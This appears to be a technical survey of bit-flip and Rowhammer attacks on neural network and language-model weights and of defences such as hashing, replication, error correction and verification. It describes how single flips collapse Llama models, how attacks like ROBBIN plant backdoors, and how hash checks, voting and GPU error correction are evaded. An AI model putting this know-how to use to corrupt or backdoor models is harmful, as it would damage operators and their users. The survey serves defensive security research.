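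BitFlipScope locates the damage once an operator knows a model is faulty. If a clean version exists, the program runs the same text through both models and finds the first block of layers where their signals diverge. It then hashes each table of weights in that block and compares individual weights only in tables whose hashes differ. For a 16-block model, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged table restored full accuracy in every test.

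Without a clean version, the program slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution in turn and measures the error. The error changes far more for the damaged block than for the others, and the operator can switch that block off. One flip lowered the MMLU score of a 3-billion-weight Llama from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the block raised it to 51%. An 8-billion-weight version fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

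The attacker in these recovery tests did not try to evade the method. An attacker who damaged many blocks would force the operator to switch off many. A backdoor would be even harder to find without a clean version, because it hardly affects the error on ordinary text.

### The window before a check

The harm from a flip depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed. RADAR checks weights as they arrive from main memory, so detection is almost immediate. LM-Fix checks before each answer goes out, but operators can run it every few minutes instead to save time. If a service answers 100 requests a second and checks every five minutes, it could send up to 30,000 answers from corrupted weights between checks.

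*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) measures how damage grows in another kind of stored data, the intermediate results that language-model servers save for text shared by many prompts, such as standard instructions. One corrupted block affects every request that reuses it, so the damage grows in proportion to the number of those requests. The paper proposes hashing each block when the server reuses it, discarding it if the hash has changed, and recomputing it from the weights, which repairs the block only if the weights are clean.

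Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals are still safe because Rowhammer is slow. They cite a study that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip on a graphics processor. However, the exposure starts only when the first harmful bit flips, and much of an attacker's time may go into searching for weak cells, which can happen before the attack on the model begins. In the BitShield study, Chen and colleagues estimate that such a search takes 17.5 hours in ordinary memory.

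As with BitShield, one bit flip is enough to stop a service that halts when the hash check fails. If the system repairs itself instead, an attacker who can repeat the flip can force it to keep making repairs. LM-Fix alerts an administrator if flips persist.

### When the check becomes the target

A 256-bit reference hash protects millions of weights, but an attacker can also target the hash. Changing it to match altered weights would take about 128 bit flips on average. Disabling the hash comparison, or a majority vote carried out in software, may take only one.

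Designers usually respond by moving the critical part somewhere the attacker supposedly can't write. RADAR keeps its signatures and key in memory on the processor chip. NeuroPots plants decoy neurons to attract an attacker's bit flips, then restores those neurons from a clean copy. It keeps the copy in a trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from other software. Yan, Qiu and Zhang put the overhead of NeuroPots at 9.7% of running time. An attacker who knows which neurons are decoys can avoid them.

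BitShield instead makes its checksum hard to skip, and it stopped 97.5% of attacks on average. No attack on the code succeeded, but 7.5% of attacks on the weights did, rising to 15.3% when the attacker tried hardest to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy by at least 3%, and the models still averaged 54% accuracy after successful attacks.

These attackers knew the defence, but they could flip only the bits that a simulated memory chip allowed, at most about 65 per million. In almost a third of the trials, they found no bits they could use. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can write anywhere.

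Even a perfect vote among copies of the weights does not protect the program that uses them. Yan, Qiu and Zhang reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library, while a ResNet-50 ran on it. Of these reversals, 85 lowered the model's accuracy and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. They also describe an earlier attack, FrameFlip, in which one bit flip in such a library corrupts every neural network that uses it. Three copies of the weights, or three separately trained models, would all give wrong results if they ran on the same damaged library, and checking the weights would not reveal the fault.

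### Separate chips, separate machines

Storing copies further apart helps only if the attacker must gain write access to each one separately. Chipkill, an error-correcting code for server memory, spreads data over several chips so that the memory keeps working when a whole chip fails. But the same processor writes to all the chips, so an attacker who can write through it can alter the data on all of them.

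Suppose three machines hold copies, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of gaining write access to each, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least two machines to control a majority, and the chance of getting them is 2.8%. With five machines, the attacker needs at least three, and the chance falls to 0.9%. Suppose also that one administrator account can write to every machine, and that the attacker has a one-in-fifty chance of capturing it. The overall risk then can't fall below 2%, however many copies the operator adds.

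Copies can also share a cause of failure that is hard to see:

- **The source.** Machines that download the weights from one corrupted file will agree with each other, and with any hash made from that file. The reference has to date from before the corruption, for example from the end of training. BitFlipScope's designers warn that saved checkpoints can themselves become corrupted.
- **Merged memory.** Some operating systems save space by finding identical pages of memory and keeping only one physical copy. Three identical copies of the weights could end up as one, and a single flip would change all three. Abumandour notes that many systems turn this feature off.
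- **Cached files.** Operating systems keep recently used files in memory. A program that reloads weights "from disk" may actually receive that cached version, which an attacker could have corrupted too.

Many services run the same model on several machines to handle more traffic. This adds no protection by itself, because each request normally goes to one machine and nothing compares the answers. Sending every request to three machines would triple the computation. The machines could instead exchange hashes of their weights, which takes much less computation, but an attacker who controls a machine can make it send the correct hash.

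Unlike copying a model, splitting it between devices leaves only one copy of each weight. Splitting may help against an attacker who can reach only one device. Galil and colleagues did not test a split model, but they restricted some attacks to the first five blocks of Qwen3-4B. The one-pass version of their attack needed 28 sign flips in those blocks to remove 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with four when it could choose from all layers, but flipping one exponent bit in those blocks was enough. Splitting also gives the attacker more devices to target. If a model needs eight devices and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 57%.

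No published study seems to have tested replicated weights against a white-box attacker who chooses which bits to flip, whether the copies share one memory or sit on several machines. The claim that keeping three copies doubles the number of flips needed therefore still rests on arithmetic rather than experiment. A proper test would also let the attacker write to the voting program and to the weights it has already approved.

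## Demonstrations on real memory

Most simulated attacks let the attacker flip any bit in the writable domain, but Rowhammer can flip only weak memory cells, usually in one direction each. The positions of these cells differ even between chips of the same model, so an attacker who can read every weight still has to test the victim's memory to learn which bits can change. Hammering also flips nearby weak cells that the attacker didn't intend to flip. A simulation may therefore underestimate how many flips an attack needs, because the best target bits aren't in weak cells, or mispredict the damage, because it omits the unintended flips.

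In 2019, Hong and colleagues narrowed this gap by simulating Rowhammer with flip records from 12 real memory chips, which varied in how easily their bits flipped. Later teams flipped bits in running machines.

### Chosen flips in ordinary memory

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) attacked 8-bit networks on a desktop computer with DDR3, an older type of memory. They found about 600,000 weak cells in the memory module, or roughly one bit in 57,000. Their search considered only the bits that a weak cell could flip in the right direction. These few cells were enough because the attacker could influence where the model's data went in memory.

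Between 2 and 24 flips reduced 12 combinations of network and task to about the level of guessing. The final stage took less than ten minutes each time, although testing the memory beforehand took about five hours for each of its banks (separate blocks of rows). For three networks, Rakin and colleagues had earlier measured the flips needed when any weight bit could change:

| Network | Flips, any weight bit | Flips, weak cells only |
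|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 24 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 23 |

The limits of real memory may account for much of this doubling, but the two searches also differed. Yao and colleagues ran their own search on the small ResNet-20 with and without these limits, and the limits raised the count only from 20 flips to 21. In ResNet-50, the 23 flips lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 0.17%. The 75.4% loss that Galil and colleagues list for DeepHammer appears to be this fall in percentage points.

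Yao and colleagues then repeated the search with only a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the weak cells. AlexNet and VGG-11 still collapsed at every level. VGG-16's accuracy did not fall all the way to chance with a thousandth of the cells, and ResNet-20 kept 15.75% accuracy with a hundredth and withstood the attack with a thousandth. ResNet-20 was the smallest of the four networks and filled the fewest pages (4-kilobyte blocks of memory), which gave the attacker fewer places to match a useful bit with a weak cell. Having few weak cells may therefore protect small models better than large ones.

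Attacking a wider ResNet-20 took 30 bit flips instead of 21, and accuracy fell to 14% rather than 11%. The extra width therefore multiplied the number of flips needed by at least 1.4, in line with the modest gains from extra width in simulations.

### Planning around unwanted flips

Yao and colleagues took care to avoid extra flips, which they found reduced the damage from their chosen ones. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a backdoor attack that accounts for every flip. For each part of the model, the attack considers the weak pages where that part could go, applies all the flips each page would produce, and keeps the best result that leaves ordinary accuracy high enough.

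The attack was tested on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 memory modules, in which 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of pages had at least one weak cell. On all three, it made the networks assign close to 90% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The undamaged networks scored 90 to 94%, so an operator who watched accuracy closely might notice the drop.

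ONEFLIP, which needs a single flip in simulation, was much less reliable on the same modules. A 32-bit VGG-16 normally classifies 93.3% of images correctly, but unwanted flips lowered that to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules, so the attack was no longer well hidden. The backdoor worked on 70 to 86% of images with the trigger.

Part of ROBBIN's success rate comes from the trigger pattern itself. Roy and colleagues tested a defence that keeps the model off every weak page, using ResNet-20 on the module with 36.7% weak pages. Accuracy on ordinary images returned to 91%. The share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class fell from 95% to 62% in the 8-bit network and from 90% to 49% in the 32-bit one. The trigger alone produces these lower rates on undamaged weights, so the bit flips added 33 and 41 percentage points.

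The defence also makes between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory unusable for weights, depending on the module. Reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor too, along with the evidence of it.

ROBBIN made 70 to 86 flips in the 8-bit ResNet-20 by hammering 13 to 16 pages, and 201 to 434 flips in the 8-bit VGG-16 by hammering 22 to 48 pages. It hammered fewer pages than it flipped bits because it could make several flips in the same page together. The number of pages is therefore probably a better measure of the attacker's work than the number of flips. A defence that requires ten times as many flips may add little work if they can all be made in one page, but much more if they have to be made in different pages.

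### One flip on a graphics card

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in that memory with Rowhammer. They tested four banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, for about 30 hours each and found eight weak cells. Six flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no flips.

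The team used four of the 0-to-1 flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. For each flip, they placed the model at up to 50 positions in memory, so that the weak cell held part of a different weight each time, and recorded the worst result. Two of the flips ruined every network. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two left ResNet50 at 80.2%.

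The difference came from which bit of a weight each cell held. A 16-bit weight fills exactly two bytes, so a weak cell always holds the same bit of any weight stored there. The two destructive cells held the top exponent bit, and the two harmless ones held fraction bits. With one of the destructive cells, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of accuracy on average, so the attacker hardly needed to choose the weight.

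The same alignment protected models with 32-bit weights. None of the cells lined up with a weight's top exponent bit, and the team found no flip that did serious damage. A longer search of the memory would probably have found a suitable cell.

No codeword on the A6000 had more than one flipped bit, so the card's optional SECDED protection could repair every flip. Nvidia recommended turning this protection on. According to Lin and colleagues, it slows machine-learning programs on the card by 3 to 10% and takes up about 6% of the card's memory.

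### Why more flips defeat the code

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, describe a stronger attack from the same university group. With error correction off, they hammered four banks on each of four Nvidia workstation cards, for 24 hours per bank. The cards' code appears to protect 16 bytes of data per codeword, so the team counted how often two or more flips fell in the same 16 bytes. The last column below gives the number of pairs to expect if the flips land at random:

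| Card | Flips found | Flips per gigabyte | Codewords with two flips | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 |

Across the four cards, 387 codewords had two flips each. The A5000 also had two codewords with three flips each, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

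The expected numbers follow from the birthday problem. If F flips fall at random among M codewords, about F²/2M pairs share a codeword. The four banks hold about 34 million codewords on the A6000 and 17 million on each of the other cards. Since the expected numbers roughly match the observed ones, ten times as many flips should produce about 100 times as many double errors and 1,000 times as many triple errors. GPUHammer produced only eight flips, for which the same formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance of even one double error, so SECDED seemed a safe defense against it.

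That rarity came from the older method of attack. GPUHammer found 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, and GPUThor found more than 7,000 times as many on the same type of card. An operator who relies on a shortage of weak cells can therefore lose that protection when attacks improve, even if the hardware stays the same.

Cojocar and colleagues showed in 2019 that Rowhammer could defeat error correction in DDR3 server memory, and another team did the same with DDR4 in 2025, according to Lin and colleagues. But until GPUThor, turning on error correction had stopped every known Rowhammer attack on this type of graphics memory.

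### Crashes and silent errors

The team could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. Across four banks, they caused one silent error and 94 errors that the code could detect but not repair, about one per hour of hammering. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent error, but for a single bank over one day.

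An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. If each recovery takes about 20 minutes, the card would be out of service nearly 23% of the time. After nine such errors in one bank in less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as eligible for replacement. An attacker who only wants this result doesn't need to know anything about the model, since two flips in any codeword the card reads are enough.

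With correction off, many of those double errors would have changed unimportant bits and gone unnoticed, so the error-correcting code makes some crashes easier to cause. But it also repairs tens of thousands of single flips that could otherwise have changed data silently. That makes it worthwhile for an operator who fears wrong answers more than downtime.

The silent error needed three flips in one codeword, and the decoder added a fourth, as SECDED theory predicts. The code therefore only triples the number of flips needed for a silent change, but it reduces the number of places where one can occur by much more. With correction off, the four banks of the A6000 had 57,247 cells that could change silently. With correction on, the team found one codeword that could.

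Suppose the attacker wants to change the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, as in GPUHammer. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so about 3,600 of the 57,247 cells should hold one, though some would flip in the wrong direction. The silent error changes four bits in fixed positions, with about a 23% chance that at least one is a top exponent bit.

The whole card has 96 times as much memory as the tested part, so it might produce about 100 silent errors, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on one event. Searching the whole card at one bank per day would take more than a year.

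The complete attack took over the host computer by corrupting the tables that control access to memory, not a model's weights. On the A6000, this took 1.1 minutes with error correction off. With it on, the attack took about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. SECDED therefore multiplied the time by about 5,000, although it raised the number of flips needed by only a factor of two or three. The preparation depends on the individual card, so an attacker would have to repeat it for each new one.

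Error detection was also weaker than SECDED theory suggests. After a double error, programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before they stopped. The decoder also often changed more bits, leaving about five wrong on average. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable for taking over the computer. Counting every detected error as harmless therefore overstates the protection, at least on this card.

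A stronger code would help a good deal at these flip rates. A code that could repair two errors in every 16 bytes would have failed only on the two triple errors on the A5000, compared with 308 codewords for SECDED. Some of its additional check bits would also be stored in weak cells, so the real gain would be smaller. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger codes such as Chipkill, but warn that these may take noticeably more storage and memory bandwidth.

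GPUThor produced no bit flips on several other Nvidia cards, including the A10, A30, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. These cards may be better protected against hammering, or may need a different attack. Some server cards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which limits the damage from a crash. But their error-correcting codes are about as strong, so an attacker who managed to cause a triple error could still get it past them.

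### When an attacker can write in bulk

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker who controls part of a machine's infrastructure can change a model and its answers. Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the technical report's warning that a privileged component can make its changes "after the normal verification steps have completed". A hash check when the model loads would therefore pass, and the machine would then run different weights.

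Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that AI systems depend on many pieces of hardware, and that compromising any one of them could let an attacker change the weights. The attacker does not have to enter through the main operating system.

The number of bit flips is a poor measure of difficulty when the attacker can write directly to memory. A program that writes 10 gigabytes per second can replace an 8-gigabyte model in 0.8 seconds, and three copies of it in 2.4 seconds. With 199 copies and a majority vote, a Rowhammer attacker would have to make 100 flips to change each bit, but this program could overwrite every copy in under three minutes. It could also compute new check bits to match the new weights, so an error-correcting code would detect no errors. Making the model depend less on any single weight would not help either, since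 the attacker could install an entirely different model.

A Rowhammer attacker may be able to reach the same position with a few bit flips. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes three attacks from the spring of 2026 that used bit flips in graphics memory to take control of the host computer. GPUThor did this with error correction on. An attacker who controls the machine can then overwrite the weights at full speed.

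The rule that the weakest part determines the attacker's effort therefore also applies to the machine that runs the model. If a defence forces an attacker to flip 64 bits in the weights, but three flips in the tables that control memory access give the attacker control of the whole computer, ruining the model takes only three flips. No published demonstration seems to have used a few flips under error correction to take over a machine and then rewritten a model on it, but GPUThor's full control of the host makes rewriting the model look easy.

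Most of the remedies concern access to the machine. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), Nvidia advised customers in August 2026 to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. Nvidia also told them to monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers go further and advise against sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other. They got past the IOMMU when they used the silent error, and found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

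Nvidia also sells confidential computing, which encrypts a model's memory to keep out even the people who run the machine. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* states that someone with privileged access to the infrastructure shouldn't be able to see the weights. It excludes physical attacks and vulnerable code inside the protected environment. The promise is also about secrecy, which doesn't by itself stop an attacker from changing the weights.

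## What a measured flip count proves

Studies report how many bit flips it takes to attack a defended network, but they get that number in three ways. Some recreate one known failure under the defence and count the bits that change. Most run a search and report the smallest set of flips it found. A few prove that no set below a certain size can work. Only a proof gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. The other two methods give upper bounds, which can be far above the true minimum.

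### Three numbers for one toy network

Suppose a network has one weight of 5, stored as a signed 4-bit integer, which multiplies a signal of 4. The output is 20, and the network fails if the output becomes negative. In binary the weight is 0101, and its top bit is worth −8. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −3 and the output into −12, so that bit is a single point of failure.

A designer replaces this weight with four weights of 5, each multiplying a signal of 1, and the output is still 20. The new network also has two idle weights in series, *a* and *b*, both zero. Weight *a* multiplies a signal of 1, an activation function turns any negative result into zero, and *b* multiplies what remains and adds it to the output. An attack on this network has three different costs:

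- **Rebuilding the known fault takes four flips.** The attacker turns all four weights into −3, which brings the output to −12 as before.
- **Progressive bit search finds three flips.** It flips one top bit after another, and the output goes from 20 to 12, 4 and −4.
- **The true minimum is two flips.** Changing *a* to 4 and *b* to −8 adds −32 to the output, which becomes −12. One flip is never enough, because the worst of the network's 24 possible single flips leaves the output at 12.

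The search misses the attack that needs the fewest flips because neither of that attack's two flips has any effect alone. The gradient for *a* is proportional to *b*, which is zero, and the gradient for *b* is proportional to the signal that passes through *a*, which is also zero.

Attacks on real models can also use more flips than necessary. Rebuilding one known failure in the rotated version of OPT-125M took 1,906 flips, while progressive bit search passed the failure threshold after 79. The search doesn't always find the minimum either. It used between 2 and 18 flips on the eight unprotected models that Liu and Chen tested, but in three of those models they had found a single bit that causes the same failure when flipped.

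This makes it hard to establish how many times more flips an attacker needs against a defended network. Dividing one search count by another gives a ratio of two upper bounds, which may be higher or lower than the true ratio. To prove that a defence multiplies the required flips by at least ten, a study needs a proven lower bound for the defended network and a working attack on the undefended one. If one flip ruins the undefended network, its minimum is known to be one, and only the defended network's minimum remains uncertain.

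### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The same problem arose with adversarial inputs, which are images or texts altered slightly to make a network misread them. Many defences looked strong against standard attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences published at leading conferences. The designers had tried adaptive attacks, but not strong enough ones. Hector and colleagues cite that work in arguing that attacks on weights need equally careful testing.

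Several defences for weights have failed in a similar way. Binary weights raised the number of flips that progressive bit search needed on a ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, according to Abumandour and colleagues. Against the same defence, the targeted search in *T-BFA* needed 35.5, which lowered the best known upper bound on the flips an attacker needs by a factor of 15.

Liu and Chen give a clearer example, because they used full knowledge of two older defences to recreate three single-bit failures. Forget and Rewire had lasted up to 46 flips against a search that did not know its settings. Against RADAR, the attacker added a second flip in the same group to restore the group's signature.

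| Model | Flips, no defence | Flips, Forget and Rewire | Flips, RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 2 |

In every case the rebuilt failure raised perplexity about as much as the original one. The same method needed thousands of flips against the paper's own defence. Those counts show only that this method needs many flips, so they are weaker evidence than a low count, which proves that an attack with few flips exists.

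Some defences assume that the attacker uses a particular kind of search. Abumandour and colleagues describe HASHTAG, which checks the layers that a gradient search would target, and two others that keep moving the weights in memory so that a precomputed list of addresses goes out of date. Their attack, CoarseHammer, works with any flip in a few small tables, so the attacker needs neither the guarded bits nor the old addresses.

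Even without a defence, a search of a large model has to skip most of its bits. Yan and colleagues say that scoring every bit of a language model is impractical. Their scanner keeps the top 0.01% of bits, ranked by a sampled estimate, then narrows these to about 1,000 using gradients and trial prompts, and ends with 15. A scan like this can find a fatal bit, but it can't show that there are none among the bits it dropped.

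### How much the count depends on the test

Hector and colleagues measured how much the result of progressive bit search depends on choices that papers often don't report. They attacked every trained network five times, using a new random set of 256 images each time.

The choice of images alone can greatly change the flip count. One of the VGG-11 networks needed 113 flips on average to fall to 11% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 52 across the five image sets.

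Flip counts vary less when the attacker's goal is less extreme. Hector and colleagues' five VGG-11 networks needed between 6.6 and 9 flips on average to fall to 50% accuracy, compared with 43 to 113 for a full collapse. They recommend giving the attacker a fixed number of flips, or reporting how many flips it takes to reach each of several levels of damage.

Training settings can also affect the count. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from 0.1 to 0.01 did not change the count for ResNet-20, but it changed the number of flips needed for collapse by about 45 in a small digit-recognition network made only of fully connected layers. In that network, the search found flips only in the last layer at the lower rate, and in three layers at the higher rate. Part of the measured gain from a defence that involves retraining may therefore come from a different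 training setting, unless the undefended network was trained with the same one.

No single version of the search is always the strongest. Confining the search to the first layer saved more than 50 flips on the digit reader that begins with a layer of kernels. On the same network without that layer, the confined search needed about 40 more flips than the ordinary one to reach 50% accuracy. A tester therefore has to run both and keep the lower count.

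### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every case. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier as the first tool to do this for bit flips. Given a quantized network, an input and a radius, it checks whether an attacker who flips up to four bits in a single weight or bias can change the network's answer for any input within that radius.

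Flipping one bit can change an 8-bit weight of 85 to 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. Up to four flips can produce 162 different values. BFAVerifier checks these together by treating the weight as a range, with positive and negative values handled separately, and calculating the highest and lowest value that each later signal could take. If these limits guarantee that the right class keeps the highest score, every flip in the range is harmless.

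The limits are conservative, so this step sometimes fails to prove that a harmless weight is safe. The tool then splits the range and tries again. If that also fails, it passes the remaining parameters to an exact solver, which either proves them safe or finds a working attack. On a sample of parameters in 8-bit networks, the range-based method took about 15 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 488 hours for checking each flipped value separately.

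Zhang and colleagues applied the full tool to small networks that recognize digits and to networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each question in the table concerns one network, one input region (or, for the aircraft, one safety rule) and one limit on the number of flips. The first row covers only a single flip in an 8-bit network given the exact image.

| Network | Questions | Proved safe | Attack found | Unsettled after an hour |
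|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six digit readers, 8,280 to 52,460 parameters | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Aircraft networks, six layers of 50 neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digit reader, 109,700 parameters | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digit reader, 129,900 parameters | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The paper lists all 360 questions in the third row as solved, but the same table records 34 timeouts. For the two larger digit readers, questions about an exact image took about 12 minutes on average, and questions with a radius of 2 took about 34 minutes.

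Larger networks were safer overall, but not consistently. A network of 28,480 parameters was safe for all 20 test images, while one of 52,460 was vulnerable on all 20. The aircraft results are the most worrying, because in 133 of 165 cases, flipping at most four bits in a single parameter was enough to violate a safety rule that the undamaged network satisfied.

The digit reader with 129,900 parameters seems to be the largest network in which anyone had verified every parameter against bit flips by late 2026. An 8-billion-weight language model is about 60,000 times larger. Zhang and colleagues also tried the range method on digit readers with up to 6.1 million parameters, but they checked only a random sample of the parameters, 1,110 in the largest network.

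A successful proof shows only that an attack needs at least two flips, because it covers up to four flips in one parameter but not one flip in each of two parameters. This minimum holds only for the inputs in the test and for flips in the weights and biases, since the tool assumes that the scales stay intact.

In another respect, the property is stricter than resistance to collapse, because an attack counts as successful if it changes the answer for one image, even if the network's accuracy on other images barely changes.

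For an exact image, a tester could get the same result by brute force. Trying every single-bit flip in the 129,900-parameter network takes about a million runs, which a graphics processor could probably finish in minutes. Hong and colleagues exhaustively tested their small networks this way. Verification adds more when the radius is above zero, because there are too many possible images to test.

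An operator can combine proofs about the network with the guarantees of copies and codes. If no change to one parameter can alter an answer, the attacker must change at least two bits. With a majority vote among three copies, changing each of those bits takes two flips, so the proved minimum rises from two to four, as long as the attacker can't write to the weights after the vote. An operator could also copy only the parameters that the verifier couldn't prove safe, which were usually less than 1% of the total. No single flip could then change an answer on the verified inputs, although the operator would probably have to copy more parameters as more inputs were added.

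### Why proofs stop at one parameter

A network of 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion parameter pairs. If each pair took as long to check as a single parameter does now, checking them all for one image would take roughly a year and a half. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking pairs in groups, but leave how to form good groups to future work.

Theory also gives a reason to expect difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares two kinds of question about a network. In the first, the weights are fixed and the input is unknown. Each signal is then multiplied by a known number, so the network's behaviour reduces to linear equations and inequalities, with some branching where an activation function can be on or off. In the second, the weights are also unknown, as when an attacker may have changed them. An unknown weight then multiplies an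 unknown signal, so the equations are no longer linear.

The difference is clearest in networks with no activation function. The standard verification problems for these networks can be solved efficiently when the weights are fixed, but Wurm proves that with uncertain weights, verification is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even when each weight can vary only within a very narrow interval.

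The theorem suggests that a verifier built for unknown inputs won't extend easily to attacks on many weights at once. It doesn't establish how hard it is to verify a network against bit flips, because it concerns the worst possible network and lets many weights vary continuously, whereas a bit flip moves a weight to one of a few fixed values. If the number of flips is limited to a few, a tester can in principle try every combination.

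### Whether a secret key counts

A defence with a secret key has two flip counts, one for an attacker who knows the key and one for an attacker who doesn't. Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle allows only the key to be secret, and in 1883 he also required that users be able to change it whenever they like. A protected network's design includes the error-correcting code, its correction limit and the choice of layers to protect. Many people know these details and an operator can't easily change them, so a flip count that depends on hiding them is weak evidence of security.

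The case for counting a key as a fair defence is that many attackers who know everything about a model have never read the victim's memory. They downloaded the same public weights and studied the published defence. Rowhammer lets them flip some of the victim's bits, but flipping a bit doesn't by itself reveal a key. If the key leaks, the operator can protect the model again with a new one. Rahaman and colleagues report that protecting their largest image classifier takes a few minutes.

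An attacker who sees all of the machine's memory will also see the key, unless special hardware hides it. Such hardware may make the key harder to replace. For example, the fuses that hold the key for SANAI's hardware checker are normally permanent. A designer could still make the working key replaceable by computing it from the permanent key and a public version number.

A key can also be too short to protect the weights, even if nobody steals it. In the version of RADAR that Liu and Chen built, each layer has a 16-bit key, so there are 65,536 possible keys per layer. An attacker who can read the weights and the stored signatures could find a layer's key by trying each one until the signatures match.

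An attacker who can't read the signatures could guess. Suppose the attacker flips the top bit of one harmful weight and of one other weight in the same group. The two changes to the group's total cancel for half of all keys, so even with the key hidden, this attack on a single point of failure escapes detection about half the time.

The flip count measured with the key hidden is a reasonable estimate for an attacker working from a downloaded copy, if the key is long enough, but not for one who sees the whole system. A study should report the counts with and without the key, as Rahaman and colleagues did, and say what prevents an attacker from reading the key. That explanation is a claim about the hardware, and testing the network cannot confirm it.
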